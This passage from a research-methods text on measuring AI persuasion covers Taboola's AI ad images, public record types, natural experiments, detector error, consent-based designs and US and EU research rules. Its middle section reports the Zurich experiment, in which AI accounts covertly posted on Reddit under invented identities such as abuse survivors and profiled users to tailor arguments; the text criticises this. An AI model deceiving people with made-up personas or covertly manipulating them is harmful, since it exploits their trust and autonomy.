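2. Within each campaign, they grouped advertisements that the advertiser had created on the same day. These "siblings" promoted the same product and led to the same web page.
3. When one sibling stopped running, they ignored later data for the others. Advertisers keep successful advertisements going for longer, which would otherwise give the winners more weight.

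This produced 1,186 sets of sibling advertisements from 202 advertisers, with about four in each set. The researchers then compared AI-made and human-made images within each set rather than across all sets.

AI and human images can have different raw click rates even when they are equally good, if one group is shown more often in campaigns that get more clicks. Suppose there are two campaigns, one for electric cars with a click rate of 1% and one for bank accounts with a rate of 0.5%, regardless of who made the image. If 52% of the AI images' impressions are for cars, their overall rate is 0.52 × 1% + 0.48 × 0.5% = 0.76%. If only 30% of the human images' impressions are for cars, their overall rate is 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 0.65%.

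Something like this seems to have happened on Taboola. Within sets of siblings, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference. Their estimates convert to about 7% fewer clicks for AI images, or 4% fewer after adjusting for price and for text and image features. The 95% interval for the second estimate runs from about 13% fewer clicks to 6% more. The 17% advantage lies well outside that interval, so the data are evidence against an advantage that large.

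### What the matching could not control

Sibling ads share a campaign, but the advertiser still picks the AI images from several that the tool offers, and the human-made siblings may include images that had already done well elsewhere. The comparison is therefore between the AI images that advertisers liked enough to use and the human-made images they had available.

Taboola's software may also have shown sibling advertisements to different people. The researchers argue that the relevant measure for this question is the combined effect of image and targeting. They also report no significant difference in daily impressions between AI-made and human-made images. This is weak evidence that the audiences were alike, because the estimate was roughly a quarter fewer impressions for AI images (p = 0.06), and even equal numbers would not prove it. Results from the first few days, when the software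 knew little about each advertisement, were similar, which is better evidence that targeting did not drive the findings.

Some of the "human" images may have come from other AI tools, because Taboola could identify only images made with its own. Any such images would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. Advertisers and Taboola staff told Exner and colleagues that such images were rarely uploaded.

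The 202 advertisers are also a small and unusual group. Only 6.25% of the 7,074 advertisers in the full data had tried the tool by mid-August 2023, and fewer had used both kinds of image on the same day. The tool relied on Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The claim that AI images outperform human-made ones when they don't look AI-made needs even more caution. Five online workers rated how artificial each of 1,751 images looked. Among images rated definitely human-made, the AI ones got about 33% more clicks than the human ones. This advantage shrank as images looked more artificial, and disappeared slightly past the middle of the scale. But the researchers did not randomise how artificial an image looked. Natural-looking images may also be better composed or suit the product better, and the researchers could adjust only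 for the visual features they measured.

The press release goes further and calls human faces the "secret ingredient" for trust. In the January 2025 paper, raters thought images with faces looked more human, and human-looking AI images got more clicks. Neither of these separate associations shows that adding a face to an advertisement would raise its click rate.

Evidence on what people did after clicking is more limited. In advertisements aimed at purchases, AI images made no significant difference to conversions per click. If the estimate uses the same scale as the one for clicks, its interval runs from about 5% fewer conversions per click to 46% more, so a large drop is unlikely. However, the researchers had no data on the web pages people reached and say they can't clearly link conversions to the images.

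Taboola supplied the data and owns the tool under test. It describes the research as a collaboration, while AdNews' *Study* (2026) describes it as commissioned by Taboola. Even the finding that AI images only match human ones helps sell a tool that is free and fast, and a marketing page from Realize, Taboola's advertising platform, uses it for that purpose. The page also presents 0.76% and 0.65% as averages across a dataset of more than 300,000 advertisements. None of this makes the analysis wrong, and the matched result is less flattering than the raw one, but other researchers can't repeat the work without access to Taboola's records.

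### Records that outsiders can use

Several other kinds of record could support research on AI and persuasion, and some are public, but each lacks something the research would need.

| Record | What it contains | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Political fundraising emails | Text, sender and date | Opens, clicks, gifts and the number of recipients |
| Crowdfunding pages | Text, target and amount raised, often with the number of donors | Visitors who did not give, and how people found the page |
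| Advertisement libraries | Text, images and dates, sometimes with ranges for spending and impressions | Clicks, purchases and gifts |
| Charity response logs | Who received an appeal, who gave, how much and when | The exact wording, and a randomly chosen group who received nothing |

Researchers can join campaigns' mailing lists to collect political emails and track how often they use false deadlines or appeals to fear, and whether their style changed once AI could write them. To study giving, researchers would have to link the emails to another source, such as the reports in which American campaigns must list people who give more than $200. These reports leave out many small donors and do not show which email, if any, prompted a gift. Matching gifts to emails by date is unreliable because campaigns send their most urgent emails just before a reporting deadline, when supporters may give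 more whatever the emails say.

Crowdfunding pages are more useful to researchers because they show both the appeal and the money raised, but they don't show how many people visited. Suppose one page raises £4,000 from 1,000 visitors and another raises £2,000 from 200. The second raised £10 per visitor and the first only £4, but the public record shows only that the first raised twice as much. Its organiser may have had more friends to send the link to, and a researcher who compared only the totals could easily credit the writing for money that came from the organiser's popularity. Sites may also remove failed or fraudulent pages, so a collection made later can miss them.

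Advertisement libraries, such as those run by Meta and Google, are useful for studying what advertisers publish but are weak evidence of what works. An advertisement can run for months because the advertiser has plenty of money or because nobody got round to replacing it. Some researchers and marketers nevertheless treat a long run as a sign of success, since advertisers tend to stop advertisements that fail. Impressions are no better as a measure of persuasion, because an advertiser can buy more of them for a message that changes nobody's behaviour.

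Response logs provide the best outcome measure of the four, because they record actual gifts and can follow the same donor for years. They are mostly private, and donors may not have agreed to their reuse. Charities also choose whom to write to, and usually favour people who gave recently. A new AI-written letter could therefore look successful just because it went to people who were already likely to give.

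A fixed mailing rule can help show whether an appeal affects giving. Suppose a charity stops writing to people two years after their last gift. Donors who last gave 23 months ago still receive the appeal, while those who last gave 25 months ago do not, although the two groups are otherwise much alike. A difference in giving between the two groups is reasonable evidence that the appeal had an effect. It does not show how the appeal affects regular donors, who are far from the two-year cut-off.

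### A tool's launch date as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes what some people receive for reasons unrelated to how they would behave. The launch of an AI tool can serve as one if the company, not its users, chose the date. Clicks or gifts may also change for other reasons, so researchers look for a similar group that did not get the tool and subtract its change. The method is called difference in differences:

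effect of the launch = change among those who got the tool − change among those who did not

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the launch, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without it.

Taboola released GenAI Ad Maker on 12 July 2023 to advertisers working in English, so advertisements in other languages could in principle serve as the comparison group. If the click rate rose from 0.71% to 0.74% in English and from 0.60% to 0.62% in other languages, the launch would appear to have added 0.01 percentage points to the English rate, the difference between the two increases.

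But after the launch, only about 3% of the images in English advertisements came from the tool. To raise the overall average by 0.01 percentage points, those images would each need a click rate about 0.33 points higher, an increase of nearly half over the original 0.71%. A small difference in trends between languages is a far more plausible explanation. When few people use a new tool, even a slight difference in trends between groups can be larger than the tool's effect on the average.

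Exner and colleagues compared sibling advertisements instead of relying on the launch in this way. They found similar results when they left out advertisements from before the release and advertisers who had joined the trial version. The launch date is an imprecise marker of when advertisers got the tool, because the trial began in February 2023 and gave some of them access five months early. Advertisers in the comparison group can also use other AI tools, which makes the two groups more alike.

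A launch is more informative when most people start using the tool at once. If a crowdfunding site switched on an AI writing assistant for every new page in one country, and most organisers accepted its draft, researchers could compare donations there with donations in similar countries. They would also need visitor numbers, because publicity from the launch could bring more visitors and raise donations even if the AI drafts were no more persuasive than the organisers' own.

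### The cost of misidentifying AI text

Taboola knew which images came from its tool, but public records of emails or crowdfunding pages don't show which texts AI wrote. A researcher might sort the texts with a detector, software that estimates whether text is AI-written. Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of AI texts it flags, and its specificity, the share of human texts it doesn't flag.

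Suppose a researcher has 1,000 fundraising emails, of which AI wrote 200. The true share of recipients who give is 12% for the AI emails and 10% for the human ones. A detector correctly identifies 80% of the AI emails and 95% of the human ones.

| | AI emails | Human emails | Total | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

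The flagged pile is one fifth human, and the other pile contains some AI emails. If the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with how well an email works, the researcher will see:

observed gap = true gap × (AI share of flagged emails − AI share of the rest)

This gives 2 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 1.5 points. The effect is a quarter smaller, so the study needs about 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

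The loss is much larger when AI text is rare. If AI wrote only 3% of the emails, the same detector would flag more human emails than AI ones, and the gap would appear as about 0.65 points. Human judgement can be even less accurate. Raters in the Taboola study judged 41% of the AI images to be likely or definitely AI-made, but also 25% of the human-made ones. Sorting those images by the raters' judgements would shrink a 2-point gap to about 0.3 points.

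A researcher who knows the error rates can divide 1.5 by 0.75 to recover the true gap. Emails from before 2020 can help estimate the false positive rate, because few if any campaigns used AI to write emails then, so nearly every email the detector flags must be a mistake. Sensitivity, the share of AI-written emails the detector catches, is harder to measure because it depends on which model wrote the text and how much a person edited it, and it may fall as models improve.

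The correction also fails if the detector's mistakes are related to how well the emails work. Suppose the 40 human emails that it wrongly flags are stiff and formulaic, and only 5% of their recipients give. The human average is still 10%, so the other 760 must do slightly better. The flagged emails then average 10.6% and the rest 10.35%, so AI's measured advantage shrinks from 2 points to a quarter of a point. If the misflagged emails did even worse, AI's emails would appear less effective than people's, although they are more effective.

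## Persuasion experiments run without consent

Existing records rarely show what caused people to act, and volunteers in an experiment know that they are being studied. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided both problems by testing AI persuasion on users of a Reddit forum who did not know they were in an experiment. Reddit, the forum's moderators and many other researchers condemned the experiment.

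### The Zurich experiment

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, the forum whose old posts OpenAI had used in its persuasion tests. Anyone who posts an opinion there can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. A delta is a behavioural outcome, but it takes only a few seconds to type and doesn't show how long the change of view lasted. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not tell the members or moderators about the study.

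From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced the comments. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account published it, usually about 15 minutes after the post appeared. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three conditions:

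- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** They also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** The replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison (2025) quotes the planned prompts, which prohibited lies about facts but allowed the models to make up a persona. Accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor, a male survivor of statutory rape and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in a public archive and found first-person identity claims in 42.9% of them. Some of these claims were as mild as calling oneself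 a centrist.

### What the draft claimed

The draft, which never went through peer review, reports that 16.8% of generic comments, 18.0% of personalised comments and 9.0% of community-aligned comments earned a delta, compared with 2.7% of comments by human members. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment randomised posts among the AI conditions, not between AI and people. The baseline covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a quick sentence. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at experienced members with at least 30 past deltas, and the personalised AI had a higher success rate than 98% of them. But most honest members can't produce a relevant life story for every argument. As Willison points out, the result may show only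 that debaters who can invent experiences beat those who stick to the truth.

The researchers also excluded every post that its author later deleted, 583 of the 1,061 they had commented on. People who found the replies unconvincing may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the success rates. If the three conditions were the same size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts produced none, the overall rate would be 6.6% (70 of 1,061), more than twice the baseline.

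The randomised comparison between personalised and generic comments is more trustworthy, and it shows almost no difference, so profiling the posters had no detectable benefit. With groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in favour of generic comments to 10 points in favour of personalised ones.

The draft also claims that users never suspected the accounts, and warns that AI bots could blend into online communities. But Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that Reddit's systems shadow-banned 21 of the team's initial 34 accounts within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else.

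### How the forum and the university responded

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the study's leader but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users what had happened.

Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever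 Seen’* (2025).

Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May the researchers had apologised and Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human. Other researchers, including Jaidka and Ahmed, have since used the moderators' archive of the comments to study the accounts' tactics without exposing anyone new to them.

### The researchers' defence

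The team argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because earlier experiments had used paid participants in artificial settings, and people who have consented can't show how users behave when they don't suspect persuasion. They wrote that a malicious actor would exploit this lack of suspicion. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and said the findings could help platforms protect their users.

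They also argued that the risk was low. Members of r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, the accounts added only 10 to 15 posts a day to the forum's 7,000 or so, and a researcher had read every comment before it went up to make sure it was harmless.

Realism matters in persuasion experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Using the open conversation to predict the effect of the hidden persuasion would have overestimated it about tenfold.

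r/ChangeMyView is an odd setting for a realistic test of persuasion. Its members invite counterarguments and reward good ones, unlike the targets of a propaganda campaign, so the Zurich success rates could easily be higher than those on ordinary forums. Kalla's experiment also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with their own chatbot, without entering someone else's community.

On social value, the moderators replied that researchers had already studied AI manipulation extensively, and they pointed to OpenAI's use of downloaded forum posts as an ethical alternative. This reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's test did not record whether anyone changed their mind. However, the study lost much of its value when the team withdrew it, because nobody can now check its figures properly.

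The human review is the least convincing part of the defence. Reviewers let through invented stories of sexual abuse, and The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer also can't predict how a rape survivor will react to a made-up story about rape.

### Consent, impersonation, profiling and harm to the forum

Critics objected to several practices that do not always occur together. The participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Upworthy tested headlines on readers without their consent, but did not deceive them about who had published the headlines. The Zurich team did not get consent and also concealed who was speaking.

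Without consent, the posters had no chance to refuse. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but that informed consent underpins respect for people and their autonomy. (Some countries' rules let ethics boards waive consent under strict conditions.)

The accounts could have hidden their use of AI without claiming to be rape survivors, and the comparison with human members would have been fairer. None of the three conditions isolated the effect of the invented identities, which weakens the possible defence that real propagandists invent identities too. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Independent Tech Research, 2025) adds that the false personas misrepresented the marginalised groups they imitated.

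The profiling raises a separate privacy problem. Members had posted publicly, but few would have expected a stranger's software to infer their ethnicity and politics from those posts in order to change their minds. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a prompt that falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The moderators also complained that the team had moved to personalised arguments without a new ethics review.

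The harm to the forum extends to people who never interacted with the bots. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Individual consent would not have solved this, because each thread also has readers who are not part of the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest that researchers consult the community as well as the individual. The moderators regularly help researchers who ask first, so the team had no good excuse for skipping this step, even though the moderators would have refused this study.

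### The Facebook precedent

Several scholars compared the case with a Facebook experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive or negative posts from 689,003 users, and the researchers counted the emotional words in what those users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones.

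The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Few users can have thought they were agreeing to let Facebook try to alter their mood. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

Users in the Facebook study saw real posts by real friends, and the company was adjusting a feed that it already filtered. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Zurich case "felt a lot more personal". But the Facebook study also had a serious fault, because it deliberately tried to make some people feel worse. With so many users, even a tiny average effect could have included real distress for a few of them, and the researchers had no way to identify them.

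### If companies can test, why can't researchers?

Defenders of such studies often point out that companies experiment on the public every day. Upworthy tested its headlines and Meta's advertisers run A/B tests, generally without asking each reader. They argue that if a company may do this to earn money, a university should be free to do it to learn something useful. In their view, banning the research would leave the results with companies without protecting anybody from the tests.

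Some evidence suggests that people judge experiments too harshly. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues described decisions to 5,873 people across 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, and either prints it on their badges, puts it up on posters, or runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to doctors with one or the other. People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even though they accepted both the badges and the posters. This objection is hard to defend when nobody knows which option works better, because the alternative is to impose an untested choice on everyone.

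Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, asked people about companies' policies and experiments that tested those policies. Participants generally found an experiment no worse than the worst policy it tested. When they accepted all the policies, they tended to accept the experiment too, even if it involved deception or was run without consent.

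Neither result does much to justify the Zurich experiment. Meyer and colleagues' finding concerns experiments in which each option is acceptable on its own, such as two honest headlines for the same article. Sending bots into a forum to pose as abuse survivors would be objectionable even if nobody measured the results. The Facebook study may not meet that condition either, since many people would object to a company hiding their friends' good news just to see what happens.

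Companies also usually run tests on their own websites or, like Meta's advertisers, with the platform's permission. Facebook and Instagram label advertisements as sponsored, so readers know someone is trying to influence them. The Zurich team had neither Reddit's permission nor the forum's, and it disguised its messages as the honest views of fellow members. Its experiment was more like a company paying for fake customer reviews, which few people would accept as a model for research.

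The argument also holds only if what companies do is acceptable. Independent Tech Research thinks companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under even less oversight than scientists face. If so, consistency is a reason to raise the standard for companies rather than lower it for researchers. The coalition wants regulators and the industry to make experiments on the public transparent, whether scientists or companies run them. Companies could still test headlines, but they would have to tell people about it.

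## Designs that measure real behaviour with consent

Telling people about an experiment at the start can change its result. Someone who knows that an AI is trying to get money from them may read its appeal more sceptically, or may donate to look generous. Disclosure had a large effect on the fundraising letters that Niu and colleagues tested, though not on political arguments.

Getting consent conflicts less with measuring real behaviour than the Zurich team implied in its defence. People can agree to join a study knowing that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. A charity that plans to label its AI-written letters faces no such conflict, because it needs to know how donors respond to labelled letters.

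| Design | What people know beforehand | What researchers record | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent with partial concealment | They are in a study, and some details will come later | Signatures, choices, gifts from a bonus | People pay attention because researchers pay them to |
| Panel with advance consent | Messages will arrive at unannounced times | Opens, clicks, gifts, purchases | Members stay more alert than other people |
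| A charity's own supporters | The charity compares appeals, and they can opt out | Gifts, repeat gifts, refunds, unsubscribing | Supporters already like the charity |
| Donated records | Which records they hand over, and why | Browsing or purchases | Confounding, and records that people have edited |
| Aggregate counts | Perhaps only a public notice | Totals for each version | Uneven delivery, and no view of individual harm |

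### Agreeing to learn the details later

Hackenburg and colleagues used partial concealment in their petition study. Participants gave informed consent, the chatbots hid their aim, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers also never asked participants to guess whether their partner was human, because most people had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. That reason doesn't apply to the donation test, which each person could take only once. Asking at the end of that test would have given at least a hint of whether people who suspected their partner was a machine donated less.

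US federal rules on research with people allow this kind of concealment with little paperwork. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online text of those rules, brief, harmless experiments on adults can be exempt from the usual requirements if participants agree in advance and researchers protect their privacy. One example is having people divide "a nominal amount of received cash between themselves and someone else", which describes most of the donation experiments covered earlier. The exemption covers studies that deceive participants about their purpose only if participants know this will happen and agree to it in advance.

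The US health department published an advisory committee's examples of what qualifies (HHS, 2017). In one, a restaurant asks customers who phone for a table to fill in an anonymous survey after their meal, and tells them they will learn some details of the study only at the end. It then suggests a service charge to some customers but not others. Participants would spend their own money in an ordinary setting, after agreeing that some details would be withheld.

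The committee rejected another example, in which a researcher poses as a date on a simulated dating app and turns every student down. The students would have agreed to some deception, but many would probably feel humiliated even after the debriefing. Similarly, someone who confides in a sympathetic fundraiser may feel foolish on learning that it was an AI.

### A panel that agrees in advance

Researchers can also ask for consent once, then observe people during their normal routines. They might tell 5,000 volunteers to expect messages from charities, shops and campaigns over the next three months, some of them written by AI, and explain that they won't reveal which until the end. Because the messages arrive in an ordinary inbox, where people can ignore them, this design measures how many people engage as well as how they respond. Studies that require participants to have a conversation can't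 measure how many would choose to engage.

Members will probably be suspicious at first. Waiting a few weeks before the first test message should help, and researchers can check whether responses change over the months. They can also send each member both AI-written and human-written messages in random order, so that a generous person counts equally toward the results for both. But one message can affect the response to the next, because someone who gave on Monday may feel no need to give on Thursday.

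A panel like this would not fit the American exemption. HHS's committee advises that the whole intervention should take no more than a few hours on a single day, although researchers can collect data for longer. The panel would need ordinary ethics review. A board may let researchers leave some details out of the consent form, but people must still get the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Researchers can probably wait until the debriefing to reveal a message's date and author, but they must tell members beforehand that some messages will ask for their own money.

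### Testing on a charity's supporters

A charity's supporters already expect appeals, and they give their own money. The charity can announce in its newsletter that it compares versions of its letters, that AI helps write some of them, and that anyone can opt out. It can then record gifts for years afterwards. It can also count how many people unsubscribe, a harm from pushy appeals that experiments don't measure when participants donate from a bonus.

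Supporters who sign up for letters haven't thereby agreed to research, and few will read the notice, so the charity should send only versions it would be content to send to everyone. This allows an honest letter drafted by AI but rules out a letter with a false deadline, even if the study is meant to test whether false deadlines work.

The results apply to people who already support the cause, so they are weak evidence of how strangers would respond. A test of ordinary letters may also need the 43,000 people per group calculated earlier, which is too many for most small charities.

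### Donated records

People can download their browsing history or past orders and hand them to researchers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so researchers don't need the company's cooperation. Researchers don't have to conceal anything, because the behaviour has already happened. If they ask for future records, people may shop differently because they know researchers will see what they buy.

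Records of this kind are still subject to the confounding that Gordon and colleagues found in Facebook's data, but adding a randomised experiment removes it. If the volunteers consented, the researchers could send an AI-written offer to a random half of them, then check everyone's order history to see who bought the product in the following month. This would also capture purchases by people who never clicked.

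Some volunteers will delete embarrassing purchases before sharing their records, which biases the comparison if one group does it more than the other. Emails and chat logs contain messages from people who haven't consented, so researchers should collect only the fields they need. In the United States, HHS's committee thought that data recorded by a device such as a Fitbit fell outside the exemption. Automatic logging by a browser extension would probably need ordinary review too.

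### Counting totals only

A charity could run AI-written advertisements in 50 randomly chosen towns and human-written ones in another 50, and give researchers only the total donated in each town. Nobody would have to volunteer, so the totals would cover everyone in those towns.

This design gives less precise estimates because people in the same town resemble each other. The correction given earlier for repeated impressions also applies here. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town, 100,000 people provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones.

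Measuring only group totals protects privacy, but it doesn't let people choose whether to take part. The researchers also can't debrief people, delete their data on request, or find out whether a few gave more than they could afford. This design is suitable only for messages that people could reasonably expect to encounter anyway. The privacy protection is also limited, because if only one person in a village donates, the village's total is that person's gift.

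### When American researchers can go without consent

The American rules cover research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so they usually don't apply to a charity that compares two letters just to raise more money. The same test falls under the rules if a federally funded university team designs it to learn about persuasion.

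Universities have ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to approve such studies. According to eCFR, a board may waive consent only if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
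- The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants receive further information afterwards.

An honest advertisement easily meets the condition on risk, because most people see advertisements every day. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization* interprets "daily life" as that of an average member of the public, not the participant's own. On that reading, researchers could not justify sending scam messages to people because those people already receive many.

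The impracticability requirement is harder to meet. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver of consent, and difficulty in getting consent is not enough. A threat to the study's scientific validity can count, but researchers who have not yet collected their data need a thorough justification. Researchers running a live advertising test may have one, since a consent box in front of every advertisement would change who sees it and how they react.

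The Zurich team argued that users had to be unaware. The American rules did not apply to the team, but under them this argument would have addressed only the practicability requirement. The invented identities would still have been hard to reconcile with people's rights and welfare. Emory IRB's *Waiver of Consent* suggests that boards consider whether people would object if they knew about the waiver, and the forum's members clearly did object.

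The final condition is hard to meet on advertising networks, because researchers usually can't contact the people who saw an advertisement. They could instead link the advertisement to a page that explains the study once the campaign is over.

Archives raise fewer consent problems. Researchers can analyse identifiable records without consent if the records are publicly available. They can also do so if they record the data without revealing who people are, and never contact or try to re-identify them. The Upworthy archive raises few such problems because it contains only totals for each headline. A charity could share its gift histories without names.

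If researchers need names, they can use broad consent, in which donors agree to future studies. Researchers must tell donors what types of research may follow, and that they might refuse some of the studies if they knew the details.

The exemption for public records covers only the analysis of existing records. Reading a forum's old posts could qualify, but using those posts to tailor messages to the people who wrote them would be a new intervention.

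### European rules on personal data

Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. Reuse for scientific research is not considered incompatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows the current wording alongside a proposed amendment, which would treat such reuse as compatible without the usual test. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, took the same approach.

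A charity may therefore be able to share archived donation records with researchers without asking every donor again. The charity and the researchers still need a legal basis for using the data, and donors may never learn that anyone has studied them. A notice on the charity's website would be a small step towards informing them.

Much depends on what counts as scientific research. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidance on this in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, explain that the draft covers both commercial and academic research and lists six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies. A later note from the Council of the EU proposes a definition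 based on principles such as independence, public benefit, ethical standards and verifiable results.

A published university study of old fundraising letters would probably meet that definition, but a company's private test to find its most profitable advertisement probably would not. The company would then need another justification for using its customers' data. Anyone in the EU can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and a charity must leave people who object out of a live test of its appeals, even if the research is valuable.

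### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all these conditions must be met. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

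A chatbot that invents a dying child to persuade pensioners to hand over their savings could meet all these conditions, while a truthful AI-written appeal for £5 would fall well short of them. A test that uses false claims to get 10p from each participant falls between these cases. The ban might not cover it because the harm is so small, so researchers shouldn't treat the ban as their ethical standard.

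The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial model that writes letters for a charity's live campaign is unlikely to qualify.

Analysing an archive of old headlines doesn't expose anyone to an AI system, so the ban doesn't apply. It could apply later if a company trained an AI writer on the archive and released it to the public.

### What volunteers can tell us about refusers

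Every design that asks for consent loses the people who say no. Randomisation still gives a fair estimate of the effect on those who agree, and simple arithmetic shows what that implies for everyone:

population effect = (share who consent × effect on them) + (share who refuse × effect on refusers)

Suppose 40% of people consent, and an appeal raises giving among them by 5 percentage points. If the effect on people who refuse would be between 0 and 5 points, the effect on the whole population is between 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 points and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 points. If 80% consented, the range would narrow to between 4 and 5 points.

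The range is valid only if the assumption about refusers holds. If the appeal annoyed them and reduced their giving by 1 point, the population effect would be 1.4 points. With no assumption, the effect on refusers could in principle be anything from −100 to 100 points, which puts the population effect between −58 and 62 points.

Researchers can improve on this by randomly varying what they pay people to take part. If £2 attracts 40% of those invited and £10 attracts 60%, the extra 20% are people who would have refused the smaller sum. Say the effect is 5 points in the £2 group and 4.5 points in the £10 group. The effect on the reluctant 20% is then:

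(0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 5) / 0.2 = 3.5 points

If the effect on the remaining 40% is between 0 and 3.5 points, the population effect is between 2.7 and 4.1 points. This assumes that everyone who would join for £2 would also join for £10, and that the larger payment does not itself change how people respond.

It also needs a lot of data. Even if each measured effect had a standard error of only half a point, the estimate for the reluctant group would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 7 points.

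Comparing subgroups of volunteers gives weaker evidence about how other people would respond. In the opinion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. But all the participants were volunteers, and the researchers acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

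### A protocol for testing AI fundraising appeals

Suppose a university and a charity want to test whether AI-written appeals raise more money than human-written ones, and whether labelling an appeal as AI-written changes how much it raises. They could recruit adults who earn £10 by completing surveys and agree to receive an email during the following month. Software would randomly send each person one of four emails: a neutral newsletter, a human-written appeal, an AI-written appeal, or that same AI-written appeal with the label. All four would contain the same donation link. The main outcome would be how much people give, as a percentage of the maximum allowed.

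For an average like this, the usual sample-size formula is *n* ≈ 15.7 × SD² / *d*², where *n* is the number of people per group, SD is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to detect. The interval around Claude's effect in the canvasser study implies a standard deviation of about 40 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take 15.7 × 40² / 3², or about 2,800 people per group and 11,200 in all. If 40% consented, the researchers would have to invite 28,000 people. Participants' earnings alone would cost £112,000.

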